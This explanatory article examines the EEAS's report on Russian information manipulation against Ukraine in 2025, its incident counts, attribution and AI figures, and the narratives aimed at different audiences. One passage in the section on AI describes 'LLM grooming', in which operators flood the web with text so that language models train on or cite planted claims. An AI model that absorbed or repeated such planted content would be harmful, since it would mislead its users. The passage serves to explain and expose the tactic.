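# Russian AI-enabled information manipulation against Ukraine in the EEAS report on 2025

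## The report, the two institutions and the terms they use

The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation worldwide in 2025. Ukraine was the most frequent target, in 112 of them. The EEAS attributed 29% of all incidents to Russia and detected the use of AI in 147, but did not say how many of either group targeted Ukraine. According to the EEAS, Russia's activity against Ukraine aimed to lower international support for the country, make it look like the instigator of attacks, and accuse Ukrainians of destabilising other countries through crime, terrorism and election meddling.

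These findings come from the EEAS's fourth annual report on foreign information manipulation, which was published on 17 March 2026 and covers 2025. The EEAS runs the EU's embassies and carries out its foreign policy under the High Representative, currently Kaja Kallas. It has worked against information manipulation since 2015. According to EEAS's *Dismantling the Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) house of cards* (2026), each annual report has added a tool. The first, in 2023, set out a method for investigating cases from open sources. The second added a framework for responding to them, the third a model for sorting the channels involved, and the fourth a "deterrence playbook", a plan to discourage such operations through sanctions, police work and platform regulation. The 2026 report is mainly about deterrence. It has one page on Ukraine, and the rest of its evidence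 about the country is spread across the chapters on trends, AI and individual operations.

The Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD) is a working body of the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, which decided on 11 March 2021 to create it. The CCD monitors Russian information operations, especially those aimed at Ukrainians, and it passed on the EEAS's findings in its own summary.

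EEAS and CCD's *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), also a joint study, covers Russian attempts to obstruct Ukraine's accession to the EU from January 2025 to May 2026. It came out on 23 June 2026, while EU governments were under pressure to open the next stages of the membership talks, as the Kyiv Independent's *Russia working to stop Ukraine's EU accession, report finds* (2026) noted. The CCD wrote the part on Ukrainian audiences, the EEAS wrote the part on audiences in the EU, and they compared the two together.

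The EEAS and the CCD count different things. The EEAS investigated around 80 incidents connected with accession, while the CCD's monitoring tool picked up 244,000 publications on the topic, with 1.39 billion views. Only some of the sources behind those publications showed signs of inauthentic behaviour. The 80 incidents cannot simply be added to the 540 in the March report, because both periods include the whole of 2025.

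Neither institution is disinterested. The EEAS serves the EU, which Russia treats as an adversary, and the other serves Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Their interests are a reason to look closely at what their terms imply, but not to dismiss their evidence, much of which rests on public posts and the work of outside researchers.

### From a single post to an operation

Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is the EU's term for roughly what newspapers call disinformation. The EEAS defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that harms or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Those responsible may be states or non-state actors, or their proxies at home and abroad.

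This definition of FIMI does not depend on whether the content is false. A covert network engages in FIMI when it circulates a genuine quotation from an EU official, trimmed to suggest that Ukraine has no prospect of membership. EEAS and CCD list this selective use of real statements among the techniques they observed. A pensioner who sincerely repeats a false rumour about Ukraine is not engaged in FIMI. Because the definition is based on behaviour, analysts do not have to judge opinions, and honest criticism of Ukraine or of enlargement does not count as FIMI. But their work is harder because they have to show coordination and an intent to deceive, and a single post seldom reveals either.

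The EEAS counts information manipulation by incident. An incident is an action by one or more actors who pursue a specific objective and intend to deceive. It consists of observables and tactics, techniques and procedures. An observable is one recorded piece of content, such as a post, article, audio clip or video. A channel is the website or account that published or spread it.

The term "tactics, techniques and procedures" (TTPs) comes from military and cybersecurity analysis. A tactic is a goal, such as making a claim look credible. A technique is an action that serves that goal, such as copying a newspaper's logo. A procedure is a particular combination of techniques, sometimes distinctive enough to point to one actor. The EEAS takes some of its labels from DISARM, a public catalogue of manipulation techniques. Two of these labels, "distort" (reframing existing information) and "divide"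 (widening splits within a society), describe most of what the EEAS saw in the incidents it attributed to Russia.

An Information Manipulation Set (IMS) is the digital footprint of a persistent operation, consisting of the behaviours, tools, techniques and resources that analysts presume to come from the same actor. The EEAS shares this definition with VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference. An IMS is distinct from the actor behind it, who may be unknown. For example, "Doppelgänger" is an IMS run by a Russian company called the Social Design Agency. In ordinary prose, an IMS can be called an "operation".

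An invented example shows how these units fit together. Suppose someone forges a news clip in which a Ukrainian minister seems to admit to stealing aid money, and 40 accounts post it, 25 on X and 15 on Telegram. That makes one incident with 40 channels and at least 40 observables, since some accounts may post the clip twice. The stolen logo, the imitated voice and the near-simultaneous posting are techniques, which analysts record as part of the incident. Because the voice is synthetic, the incident counts as one AI case, however many people watched the clip. Ten such clips in the weeks before a vote, all with the same objective, would be ten incidents and one campaign. If the same accounts, editing style and posting routine then turn up month after month, analysts name the pattern and treat it as an IMS, even if they don't know who is paying for it.

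If the 40 accounts are fake and act together while hiding who runs them, the EEAS calls this coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Such accounts like and share one another's posts, which inflates the visible numbers. Organic engagement means the views, shares and replies that come from real users. It is usually much smaller than the fake engagement, and it is a better measure of whether people paid attention.

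The EEAS encodes every incident in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a data format that cybersecurity teams devised for exchanging threat reports. An analyst enters the parts of an incident as separate items, rather than as a written narrative, and records the links between them, such as which account published a video and which technique the video used. Another institution can then load the file and search it alongside its own cases. Analysts can also find channels that repeatedly appear together in incidents, which is how the EEAS built its network maps. On those maps, a line joins two channels that took part in the same incident, and a channel's dot grows with the number of incidents it was involved in. STIX standardises how analysts record their judgements but doesn't ensure that those judgements are correct.

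### The four layers of channels

The EEAS introduced the FIMI Exposure Matrix in its third report. The matrix sorts channels by whether they are open about their connection to a state and whether analysts can prove one. It separates cases such as a foreign ministry's website and an anonymous Telegram account, which may carry the same claim but are tied to the Russian state by very different evidence. EEAS's *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations* (2025) presents the matrix with a drawing of an iceberg.

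| Layer | Open or covert | What places a channel there | Russian examples | Share of the most active channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official state | Open | A government body or its representative runs it | Foreign ministry; Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) | 2.5% |
| State-controlled | Open | Bodies appointed by the state control its editorial line | The news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti; the broadcaster RT | 7% |
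| State-linked | Covert | Evidence of state direction that the channel does not disclose | Rezident, an anonymous Telegram channel | 4.5% |
| State-aligned | Covert | No proven tie, but systematic alignment with channels whose tie is known | Portal Kombat, a network of republishing websites | 86% |

The shares refer to the roughly 3,000 channels that recurred most often in the EEAS's 2025 incidents, Chinese as well as Russian. Another chapter of the report puts the state-aligned share of these core channels at 91%, and the EEAS does not explain the difference. On either figure, the large majority of the channels have no proven connection to any state.

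Channels in the two open layers are easy to identify by their ownership, their appointments or a ministry's name at the top of the page. State-linked channels require investigation. The Security Service of Ukraine, for example, has connected Rezident and several similar Telegram channels to a unit of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Other channels belong in this layer because a person with strong government ties controls them or a state body covertly directs them.

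State-aligned channels are difficult to identify because analysts must rely mainly on patterns of behaviour. They look for accounts that repeatedly appear in the same incidents as known Russian outlets or post the same material at about the same time. Sometimes there is also technical evidence. The CCD found that two Telegram networks, one of them posing as local Ukrainian news services, gave their readers the same contact bot. A shared bot is good evidence that two networks are connected, but weaker evidence that Moscow directs either of them. Appearing in the same incidents is weaker evidence still, because an enthusiast who copies RT every morning would produce much the same pattern as someone paid to do so.

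The EEAS calls such channels unattributed, meaning that it has not tied them to a particular actor. The term also applies to incidents. An unattributed incident may show many signs of coordination with Russian infrastructure but lack enough evidence to establish who ordered it.

The layers are also less clearly separated than a table suggests. EEAS and CCD call the distinction between state-linked and state-aligned "analytical rather than absolute". They also place Undercut, an operation built on short videos, in the unattributed layer but attribute it to the Social Design Agency in the same passage.

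The layers matter because claims move between them. Most commonly, the SVR issues a press release citing anonymous intelligence sources, TASS or Sputnik reports it as news, and covert channels then translate and adapt it for readers in different countries. By the time the claim reaches a Polish or German reader, the press release is no longer mentioned. Passing a claim through intermediaries to hide its origin is called information laundering. It also works in the other direction, when an anonymous account plants a story and official outlets report it as something people are already talking about.

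### What "AI" covers

The EEAS uses the term AI for tools that help produce or distribute content. This covers both a generated logo on a fake news site and a wholly synthetic video of a president. The fact that an incident involved AI is therefore weak evidence of how convincing the result was or how much of the work a machine did.

In the simplest case, an operator prompts a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to generate an article for a fabricated news site or comments for fake accounts to post. The EEAS found that such texts followed near-identical templates across many languages, which is convenient for operators but also gives investigators a useful clue.

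Operators use machine translation and paraphrase to rework existing text. They can turn a Western newspaper's report into a partisan version, or rewrite a state broadcaster's article so that it no longer resembles its source. The second use automates most of the work of information laundering. Translation also lets a small team address a dozen countries without employing anyone who speaks their languages.

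An AI voice-over reads a script in a generic voice. In voice cloning, software extracts the characteristics of a particular person's speech from recordings, then reads any script the operator supplies in that person's voice. The EEAS observed a move from voice-overs to cloning during 2025. An operator can lay a cloned voice over genuine footage of the speaker, so that only the speech is fabricated.

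Generated images include photographs, cartoons, infographics, and the logos and profile pictures that make a fake outlet or account look established. Video ranges from real footage altered with AI to entirely generated scenes. The EEAS judged that some impersonations were becoming credible. But much of the year's AI material was poor because the operators cared more about volume than quality.

Unlike all of these, LLM grooming is aimed at software. The operator floods the web with text in the hope that language models will take it in. Developers may collect the pages as training data, so that the claims shape what a model later produces, or a chatbot may find the pages in a web search and cite them. Neither route requires many human readers, so a website with almost no visitors could still be worth running. The EEAS suspects one Russian network of grooming but does not treat its success as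 established. In June 2026 it wrote that the effect of mass-produced content on language models still needed systematic assessment.

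## What the figures count: 112 incidents, 29 per cent and 147 uses of AI

The headline figures all come from the same 540 incidents, which the EEAS detected and analysed in 2025. It published separate totals by country attacked, state responsible and use of AI, but no totals combining these categories, so nobody outside the EEAS can work out how far the groups overlap.

Incidents also differ greatly in size. A forged letter that three Telegram channels share counts as one incident, and so does a video that hundreds of accounts repost for a week. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how much material Russia put out or how many people saw it. Over the year, the EEAS recorded about 43,000 observables and 10,500 channels, an average of about 80 pieces of content and at least 19 channels per incident. The true average for channels is higher because many of them took part in more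 than one incident.

### Ukraine's 112 incidents

The EEAS lists the 15 countries that its incidents targeted most often. The percentages below are shares of the 540 incidents.

| Country | Incidents | Share of 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 112 | 20.7% |
| France | 107 | 19.8% |
| Moldova | 94 | 17.4% |
| Germany | 71 | 13.1% |
| United States | 51 | 9.4% |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 6.7% |
| Armenia | 18 | 3.3% |
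| Poland | 17 | 3.1% |
| Belgium | 16 | 3.0% |
| Syria | 15 | 2.8% |
| Romania | 14 | 2.6% |
| Japan | 13 | 2.4% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 13 | 2.4% |
| Spain | 11 | 2.0% |
| Italy | 11 | 2.0% |
| Sum | 599 | 110.9% |

The 15 counts add up to 599, which is 59 more than the number of incidents, so some incidents must be counted for more than one country. The real overlap is larger, because the EEAS found more than 100 targeted countries in all. At least 86 of them are outside the table, and each must have been targeted at least once. Including them brings the sum to 685 or more, an average of at least 1.27 countries per incident.

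For example, the EEAS reproduces a map, falsely credited to the French armed forces, on which Ukraine's allies divide the country among themselves as repayment for their aid. The map targets both Ukraine and France, so an analyst could reasonably record both.

Ukraine's share is therefore 112 out of 540 incidents, or about one in five. Some of the other 428 may also have concerned Ukraine, because support for Ukraine was among the topics that the EEAS saw operators exploit when they attacked France, Germany, Poland and other European countries. For example, a story about a French president squandering money on Kyiv would be missing from the 112 if analysts recorded it under France alone.

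The EEAS uses "target" both for the country a story attacks and for the audience it is meant to reach, and doesn't say which of these its country counts record. For example, a German-language video that portrays Ukrainian refugees as criminals targets Ukraine in the first sense and Germany in the second.

Ukraine's lead over France is only five incidents. A gap that small could easily be due to chance even in a random sample of 540, and the EEAS did not draw a random sample. On the 2025 numbers alone, it is safer to treat the two countries as level.

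### What "attributed to Russia" means

The four counts in the EEAS's attribution chart add up to 540. The count of four incidents appears to cover those in which both Russian and Chinese networks took part. The EEAS describes such cases as rare and says they mostly involve one side opportunistically amplifying the other's content.

| State responsible | Incidents | Exact share | Share as published |
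|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 157 | 29.1% | 29% |
| China | 31 | 5.7% | 6% |
| Both | 4 | 0.7% | none |
| Unattributed | 348 | 64.4% | 65% |

The published 65% is slightly too high, since 348 out of 540 rounds to 64%. The EEAS may have grouped the four joint incidents with the unattributed ones, which gives 65.2%, or it may have subtracted 29 and 6 from 100. Adding the four to Russia's total instead gives 161 incidents, or 29.8%. The "approximately 30%" in the CCD's summary, which the Ukrainian news agency UNN relayed in *Russia is increasing the scale of AI-powered attacks*, is fair with or without the joint incidents.

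The EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents to Russia, meaning that it could tie them to the Russian state. Some of the other 71% may also be Russian, because the EEAS found signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure in the incidents it could not attribute. All 540 therefore have a proven or suspected connection with one of the two countries. This is partly because the EEAS's monitoring concentrates on Russia and China, according to *The threat landscape*, so the 29% does not measure Russia's share of information manipulation worldwide.

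Two of the operations most relevant to this subject, Storm-1516 and Operation Overload, are probably not counted in the 29%. The EEAS names both as users of cloned voices and AI-generated video, and describes them as aligned with Russia but "non-attributed", so their incidents appear to belong among the 348. The EEAS does not explain how it classifies mixed cases, however, so some may have been counted among the 157. For example, if an anonymous account posts a Storm-1516 video and the state news agency TASS reports it the next day, the incident involves both an unattributed source and a Russian state outlet.

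By contrast, the EEAS names two sanctioned Russian companies as Doppelgänger's operators, so its incidents could well count as Russian, although they may resemble Overload's in purpose and method. The 29% therefore depends a good deal on which operations have operators that investigators have identified.

Readers can easily lose track of this because EEAS texts also use "attributed" for the link between a piece of content and an operation. One EEAS chart gives the volume of content "attributed to" Storm-1516 and Overload. A video can therefore be attributed to Storm-1516 without being attributed to any state. In June 2026, EEAS and CCD wrote that AI appeared largely in activities "attributed to Russian IMSs" (Information Manipulation Sets), in a passage whose main example was Overload. Elsewhere in the March report, the EEAS includes IMSs in the media infrastructure that Russia mobilises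 against elections. That is a reasonable judgement about who benefits from them and who is probably behind them, but it rests on a looser standard than the 29% figure does.

The EEAS attributed a role to Russia in 161 incidents. If Russia was also involved in every unattributed incident, the figure would be 509, or 94% of the total. The true figure lies between the two and is probably well above 161. China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge* describes Russia as still dominating the landscape, which is right for the attributed incidents, since Russia had a part in 161 of 192, or 84%. The same share can't be assumed for the unattributed incidents, because whether analysts can attribute an incident depends on how openly the actor works, and Russia and China may differ in that.

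#### Channels give a different percentage

The EEAS gives two figures for the share of state-aligned channels among the roughly 3,000 most active, 86% and 91%, a difference of about 150 channels. The 91% figure accompanies the network map, on which 7% of channels are attributed to Russia and 2% to China.

A likely explanation is that someone counted the covert state-linked channels with the state-aligned ones. Those two layers are 4.5% and 86%, which add up to 90.5%, or 91% after rounding. The open state channels would be the remaining 9%. But the EEAS explicitly says that the attributed group on its map includes state-linked channels, so if this explanation is right, the EEAS's description of the map is wrong.

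Neither figure conflicts with the 29%, because the share of channels and the share of incidents measure different things. Russian-attributed channels can make up 7% of the network and still appear in a much larger share of incidents, since TASS, RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti appear repeatedly. That is also why these four outlets are among the largest dots on the map.

### 147 incidents with AI

The EEAS recorded AI in 41 incidents in 2024 and 147 in 2025. That is 106 more, and 106 divided by 41 gives the published rise of 259%. Put more simply, there were about 3.6 times as many. The 147 make up 27.2% of the year's incidents, which leaves 393 in which analysts recorded no AI. (The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Russia and China stepping up hybrid pressure on the EU's information space* (2026) has AI in all 540, which is a mistake.)

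The figures do not support Kaja Kallas's statements, in her foreword to the March report, that the use of AI had "increased exponentially" and that AI-generated videos and images had become "the new norm". Two annual totals are too few to establish exponential growth. Nearly three in four incidents have no recorded use of AI, though it may be the norm within particular operations.

A larger sample does not explain the rise. The third EEAS report, published on 19 March 2025, covers 505 incidents (EEAS, 2025). If the 41 AI cases of 2024 are among them, 8.1% of those incidents involved AI, and the same share of 540 incidents in 2025 would have been only 44 cases.

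Other explanations for the 259% increase are harder to exclude. Part of it may come from a change in which operations were active, since the EEAS found that Overload greatly increased its activity in 2025. Part may also come from a change in which operations the EEAS watched, since it has concentrated in recent years on tracking Information Manipulation Sets. An analyst who follows Overload and Storm-1516 closely will log many more incidents with cloned voices than one who follows the press releases of Russian ministries. A real increase of uncertain size is still very likely, because AI tools became cheaper and easier to use over the same period.

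Detecting AI use is also difficult, and the EEAS does not describe how its analysts decide that a text, voice or picture is synthetic. Sometimes the operators leave direct evidence. On one network of websites linked to Chinese state media, investigators found error messages and AI prompts published on the pages, and prompts for an image generator in the names of picture files. On Paperwall, another Chinese-aligned network, the EEAS saw signs of automated translation but no clear evidence that a large language model had done it. Competent AI-written text leaves fewer traces than a clumsy video, so the count of 147 probably leaves out some uses, more often in articles and comments than in videos.

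The figure of 147 counts slight and extensive uses of AI equally. It also includes Chinese activity, such as cartoons by the Spamouflage network. The EEAS saw at least 50 of these cartoons that portrayed the EU as subordinate to the United States.

### Why the figures give no AI count for Ukraine

The average rate of AI use, 27.2%, is not specific to Ukraine, so it is not a reliable guide to how often AI featured in attacks on the country. Applying it to the 112 incidents against Ukraine gives about 30 AI incidents. The same calculation gives 29 for France and 26 for Moldova. The Moldovan figure is probably too low, because the EEAS singles out the Moldovan elections as an occasion when operators made particular use of AI to impersonate people.

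The published totals are compatible with very different answers:

- Suppose that AI was half as common in incidents targeting Ukraine as it was on average. About 15 of the 112 would involve AI, and the other 428 incidents would contain the remaining 132, a rate of 31%.
- Suppose instead that it was twice as common. About 61 of the 112 would involve AI, which leaves 86 for the rest, a rate of 20%.

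Neither case looks strange, and the arithmetic alone would allow any number from 0 to 112.

There are reasons to expect a departure from the average in either direction. Much of the fabricated material about Ukraine was crude. The EEAS mentions poorly edited screenshots, fake letters and false maps on Telegram, none of which requires AI. Overload also devoted a smaller share of its output to Ukraine than in earlier years. But Overload and Storm-1516 both pushed stories about Ukrainian refugees before the Polish and German elections, and both rely heavily on synthetic video and audio.

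The same objection applies to attribution. Twenty-nine per cent of 112 is about 33 incidents, but the true number could easily be higher, because Russia's foreign ministry and intelligence services regularly publish statements about Ukraine under their own names. Multiplying the two percentages to get nine AI incidents against Ukraine attributed to Russia would be worse still, because it assumes that AI use and attribution are unrelated. They are probably related, since two of the most prominent users of AI are unattributed.

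The FIMI Explorer, the EEAS's interactive version of its network map, does not appear to provide the missing breakdown. The EEAS describes it as a dashboard for navigating networks and the connections between them. EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's project for exposing Russian disinformation, says users can view the data by threat actor, Information Manipulation Set and target. Neither description mentions a list of incidents or a filter for AI. A map of links between channels and targets cannot replace a list of incidents, because the same channel may have attacked Ukraine in one incident and France in another.

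The EEAS could settle the matter by publishing a small table that cross-tabulates incidents by target, attribution and AI use. This would not require any new investigation, because the EEAS has already encoded every incident, including the techniques used, in a searchable format.

### Why 112 does not show a decline

About half of the 505 incidents in the third report, roughly 250, were aimed at Ukraine. A year later the number was 112. Other changes between the two reports suggest that this drop is not reliable evidence that Russian attacks on Ukraine fell by more than half during a year of full-scale war.

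| | Third report | Fourth report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 505 | 540 | +7% |
| Incidents targeting Ukraine | about half | 112 | down by more than half |
| Incidents with AI | 41 | 147 | +259% |
| Channels | about 38,000 | about 10,500 | −72% |

The channel totals in the last row depend heavily on what the collectors included. If they measured Russian and Chinese activity, almost three quarters of the channels would have vanished in a year, and the EEAS doesn't draw that conclusion. EUvsDisinfo wrote that the number of operational channels had increased, although the totals fell. It may have meant the recurring channels on the map, but it doesn't explain.

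Both rises and falls in these figures need to be read with caution. The EEAS writes that attacks increased "in frequency and intensity" in 2025. On frequency, its published totals show a 7% increase in the incidents it detected, but its notes on the data rule out reading this as a trend in attacks overall.

The most likely reason for the lower Ukrainian figure is that other countries took up more of the sample. The number of incidents outside Ukraine rose from about 250 to 428. Nearly half of all incidents in 2025 followed a specific event, especially breaking news or an election. The EEAS examined Russian activity around votes in Germany, Poland, Romania, Moldova, the Czech Republic and Côte d'Ivoire, and Moldova alone accounts for 94 incidents. Investigating and encoding each incident takes time, so work on Moldova leaves analysts less time for Ukraine.

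Some of the shift may be real. The EEAS found that nearly half of Overload's impersonation videos attacked Moldova or Armenia, while the shares for Ukraine, France and Germany fell. But Overload's output also grew greatly, so a smaller share need not mean fewer videos about Ukraine.

Other evidence from the same institutions weighs against a decline. On the narrower subject of EU membership, EEAS and CCD judged that Russia had steadily continued to target Ukrainian audiences while putting a growing share of its resources into persuading audiences in the EU and beyond. They suggest this is because Ukrainians' support for membership remains high, so opinion in the EU is more likely to decide the outcome. If they are right, attacks on Ukraine will more often be stories aimed at foreign audiences, such as one for Germans about their own government's spending. Whether such a story is recorded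 under Ukraine, Germany or both depends on how an analyst enters it.

### A selective sample, mostly from X

The EEAS acknowledges these limits, though in a disclaimer and a footnote. It calls its data a "selective, time-bound sample" and does not claim that its findings are exhaustive or representative. The sample doesn't cover all regions or languages, and the EEAS accepts that the real scope of the operations could be far larger. A margin of error would be meaningless here because the sample wasn't drawn at random.

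The output of individual Russian operations suggests how much lies outside the sample. The EEAS estimates that Portal Kombat published around 10,000 articles a day in 2025. At that rate, it would take less than five days to match the 43,000 observables that analysts recorded across all operations that year. Overload made more than 700 videos, which is more than the total number of incidents the EEAS recorded.

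The sample is also very uneven across platforms. X accounts for 88% of the observables, or about 38,000 items, and the other 18 platforms share the remaining 5,000 or so. The EEAS gives three reasons: networks of fake accounts are present on X, such accounts are easy to create there, and researchers can get its data more easily than data from most large platforms, which restrict access. Only the first two reasons concern what the operators do, and the EEAS does not estimate how much each of the three contributes, so the 88% figure can't be used to show that Russia prefers X to anything like that degree.

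This is a serious gap for Ukraine. The EEAS notes that many incidents targeting Ukraine and Eastern Europe appear on Telegram, which is popular there. A sample weighted towards X will tend to catch operations in French, German and English and miss what circulates in Ukrainian and Russian. However, the 88% is a share of pieces of content, not incidents. A single incident may begin with one Telegram post and collect 200 reposts on X, but it would still count as one incident against Ukraine. The bias in the country counts is therefore probably smaller than 88% suggests, but it most likely leads to an undercount of incidents against Ukraine.

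It may also push up the share of incidents with AI. Overload relies mainly on fake accounts on X, where its videos are relatively easy to find. Equally good coverage of Telegram might have added more forged letters and doctored screenshots, which would have lowered the 27%.

Academic criticism has focused more on the concept behind the counts than on the counts. Proto, Lamoso-González and Bouza García (2025) studied how the EEAS came to speak of foreign information manipulation instead of disinformation in *The EU's FIMI Turn*, a peer-reviewed article published ten months before the March report. They argue that the EEAS recognised how little the EU could do about misinformation in general, so it chose a framing that made the problem more manageable and matched its own mandate, and began to treat disinformation much like a conventional security threat such as a cyberattack.

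This framing counts information operations as incidents, but they lack the natural boundaries of cyberattacks. In a cyberattack, an intruder enters a particular system, so there is usually a definite number of breached systems. The incident count for information operations therefore reflects analysts' decisions as well as Russian behaviour.

The unit is still useful. Institutions that want to compare cases, or to ask a platform to remove a network, need to mark where one case ends and another begins, and the EEAS's definition lets them do that. It is less suited to measuring growth. The EEAS also has an interest in reporting growth, since it uses the same report to call for sustained investment in work against information manipulation.

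## The stories told about Ukraine and the audiences they were meant for

The EEAS sees three aims in Russian activity against Ukraine: to reduce foreign support for it, to blame it for attacks, and to accuse it of crime and meddling abroad. A single story can serve more than one of these aims. The claim that Ukraine sabotaged a Polish railway, for example, blames Ukraine for an attack and gives Poles a reason to distrust Ukrainian refugees.

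### Aid as a waste of money

The stories meant to reduce support for Ukraine are mostly about money. They portray aid as wasted, and EU leaders as profiting from the war and trying to prolong it. One example came from the Russian Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation under EU sanctions that was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. In January 2026 it published a supposed investigation claiming that Ukrainian politicians had laundered illicit funds through cryptocurrency. The investigation looked like investigative journalism and included an infographic of the politicians supposedly involved, but EEAS and CCD judged it inauthentic.

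Russian diplomats make similar accusations openly. They say that Ukraine will inevitably lose because its leaders steal EU funds. This suggests to Ukrainians that fighting is futile and to Europeans that their help is useless.

### Blaming Ukraine for attacks

Russian official channels and state media regularly claim that Ukraine and its Western partners stage attacks in Ukraine or the EU to implicate Russia and draw the EU into the war. The EEAS saw operators use this "false flag" claim mostly after breaking news, and it names three events from 2025.

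The first was at Chernobyl, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) heard an explosion at 01:50 on 14 February. Ukraine told them that a drone had hit the New Safe Confinement, the structure that covers the reactor destroyed in 1986, according to the IAEA's *Update 275* (2025). The inspectors examined the damage the next day, and *Update 276* (2025) confirms that the drone had pierced a hole in the structure. No radiation escaped, but after a fuller assessment in November, the IAEA concluded that the structure had "lost its primary safety functions", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Raises Concerns About Safety at Chernobyl*.

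The IAEA confirmed the strike and the damage but did not say who launched the drone. The plant's Ukrainian operator, Chornobyl NPP (2025), says it was a Russian strike drone with a high-explosive charge. Russia was sending attack drones into Ukraine almost every night at the time, so the Ukrainian account is much more plausible than a staged attack.

On the night of 9–10 September, about 20 drones entered Polish airspace during a Russian attack on Ukraine, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some down. The EEAS calls the incursion Russian and believes the stories accompanying such incidents were meant to manage public perception and test how countries would respond. The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, has repeatedly accused Ukrainian intelligence of staging operations in Poland to start a war between Russia and the EU.

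In mid-November, an explosion damaged the railway line from Warsaw to Lublin, which carries supplies towards Ukraine. Russian sources quickly blamed Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told the Polish parliament that the suspects were two Ukrainian citizens who worked for Russian intelligence and had fled to Belarus. By the Polish account, Ukrainians caused the explosion on behalf of Russia, but a story can easily go from blaming Ukrainians to blaming Ukraine. The suspects' nationality probably made the accusation more believable to Poles, but the EEAS leaves it out.

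Such accusations are more effective when made quickly, because investigators may need days or weeks to establish who was responsible, and until then there is no official finding to contradict a false claim.

### Refugees and elections

Germany held a parliamentary election on 23 February 2025, and Poland held a presidential election in two rounds, on 18 May and 1 June. Before both votes, Overload and Storm-1516 spread stories that falsely accused Ukrainian refugees of terrorism and other crimes. Anonymous Telegram channels also promoted forged documents alleging Ukrainian interference in the votes. Some of the content in both countries warned of terrorist attacks on election day, but Ukrainian refugees carried out no such attacks on those days. The EEAS thinks late-stage stories of this kind were partly meant to keep people from voting.

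Russian outlets made similar claims under their own names. Around Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026, the news agency TASS and the state-linked outlet International Reporters accused President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of ordering Ukraine's security service to disrupt the vote, including by wiretapping and inciting riots. Belarusian state media repeated the wiretapping claim.

The EEAS and CCD warn that portraying refugees as a threat could incite violence against Ukrainians in the EU, but they do not cite a case in which it did.

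### Different messages for different audiences

The three aims stay much the same from country to country, but operators choose the version most likely to cause resentment locally.

| Audience | Main message | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainians | The war is hopeless and the EU is untrustworthy | Exhaustion after years of war |
| Germans | Aid to Ukraine makes Germans poorer | Economic worries |
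| French | Ukraine runs vast criminal schemes, with French leaders' help | Distrust of political leaders |
| Poles | Ukrainian refugees are dangerous and hostile to Poland | Refugee numbers and wartime history |
| Sub-Saharan Africans | Ukraine backs local terrorists and criminals | Armed conflict in the region |

The content for Ukrainians is often in Russian, and it also serves to justify the invasion to Russians. For European and global audiences, operators work mainly in English, German, Polish, French and Spanish. Analysts can usually infer the intended audience from a story's language, platform and subject, but they can't tell from these who saw it.

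Operators can also use the same history to turn two peoples against each other. During the Second World War, Ukrainian nationalists killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians in Volhynia and Eastern Galicia. The operation Undercut told Poles that Ukrainians don't respect the victims. Content for Ukrainians combined the Polish parliament's decision to make 11 July a day of remembrance with two unrelated matters: the Polish president's remarks about a logistics hub in Rzeszów and the legal rights of Polish citizens in Ukraine. Together these were supposed to show that Poland might one day claim Ukrainian land.

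Some of the messages contradict each other. Ukrainians hear that the EU is prolonging the war at their expense, while Europeans hear that Ukraine is trying to drag them into it. The CCD considers such contradictions deliberate, because they wear people down and make it harder to know what to believe. They also carry little risk for the operators, since few people see both versions.

In Africa, Russian outlets portray Russia as a stabilising force and Ukraine as an accomplice of armed groups. Sputnik Africa and RT's French service translate statements by Russian and African officials, and by supposed experts who include representatives of Wagner. The accusation against Ukraine has a basis in a real episode that the EEAS does not mention. In July 2024, rebels in northern Mali defeated a column of Malian soldiers and Wagner fighters, and a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence hinted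 that the rebels had received useful information. Mali broke off relations with Ukraine, whose foreign ministry denied involvement. The episode makes it easier to believe the broader claim that Ukraine supports terrorism across the region, but does not justify that claim.

However, Ukraine was probably not the main subject of information manipulation in Sub-Saharan Africa. In a review of its 2025 activities, the EEAS (2026) names campaigns for reparations from former colonial powers and the promotion of military rule as the two dominant trends there.

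### The five Ds

Analysts also classify stories by their purpose. One common scheme is the "5 Ds". Four of them come from the influence-operations researcher Ben Nimmo, whose 2015 study *Anatomy of an Info-War* dealt with Russian propaganda about Ukraine. A working group on misinformation added the fifth, "divide", in 2019, according to the DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0001* (2022). Stories about Ukraine supply examples of each:

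- Dismiss: reject criticism by attacking the critic, for instance by calling reports of Russian strikes Western propaganda.
- Distort: "twist the narrative" by changing the framing around real information or images, as the DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0076* puts it. The quotation out of context is a typical case.
- Distract: turn attention to something else, such as Ukraine's supposed role in an attack for which Russia is the main suspect.
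- Dismay: frighten people, for example with warnings of terrorism on election day.
- Divide: set groups within a community against each other, in the definition of the DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0079*. Stories that turn Poles against Ukrainian refugees do this.

Under this scheme, the main purposes of the incidents that the EEAS attributed to Russia were to distort and divide, while the most prominent purpose of those it attributed to China was to dismiss criticism.

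The finding for Russia covers incidents against all targets, not only Ukraine. It also excludes unattributed incidents, which probably include most of the work of Storm-1516 and Overload. It may therefore describe ministries and state media better than covert operations. A ministry speaking under its own name has more reason to reframe a real event than to invent one, while an anonymous network risks little by fabricating a video.

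The labels also overlap. Blaming Ukraine for the Chernobyl strike distorts a real event and distracts from Russia's likely responsibility. A story about a refugee planning a bombing both frightens and divides people. DISARM treats all five labels as objectives, so analysts have to infer from a story what its makers wanted to achieve, and they could reasonably disagree.

### Stories about joining the EU

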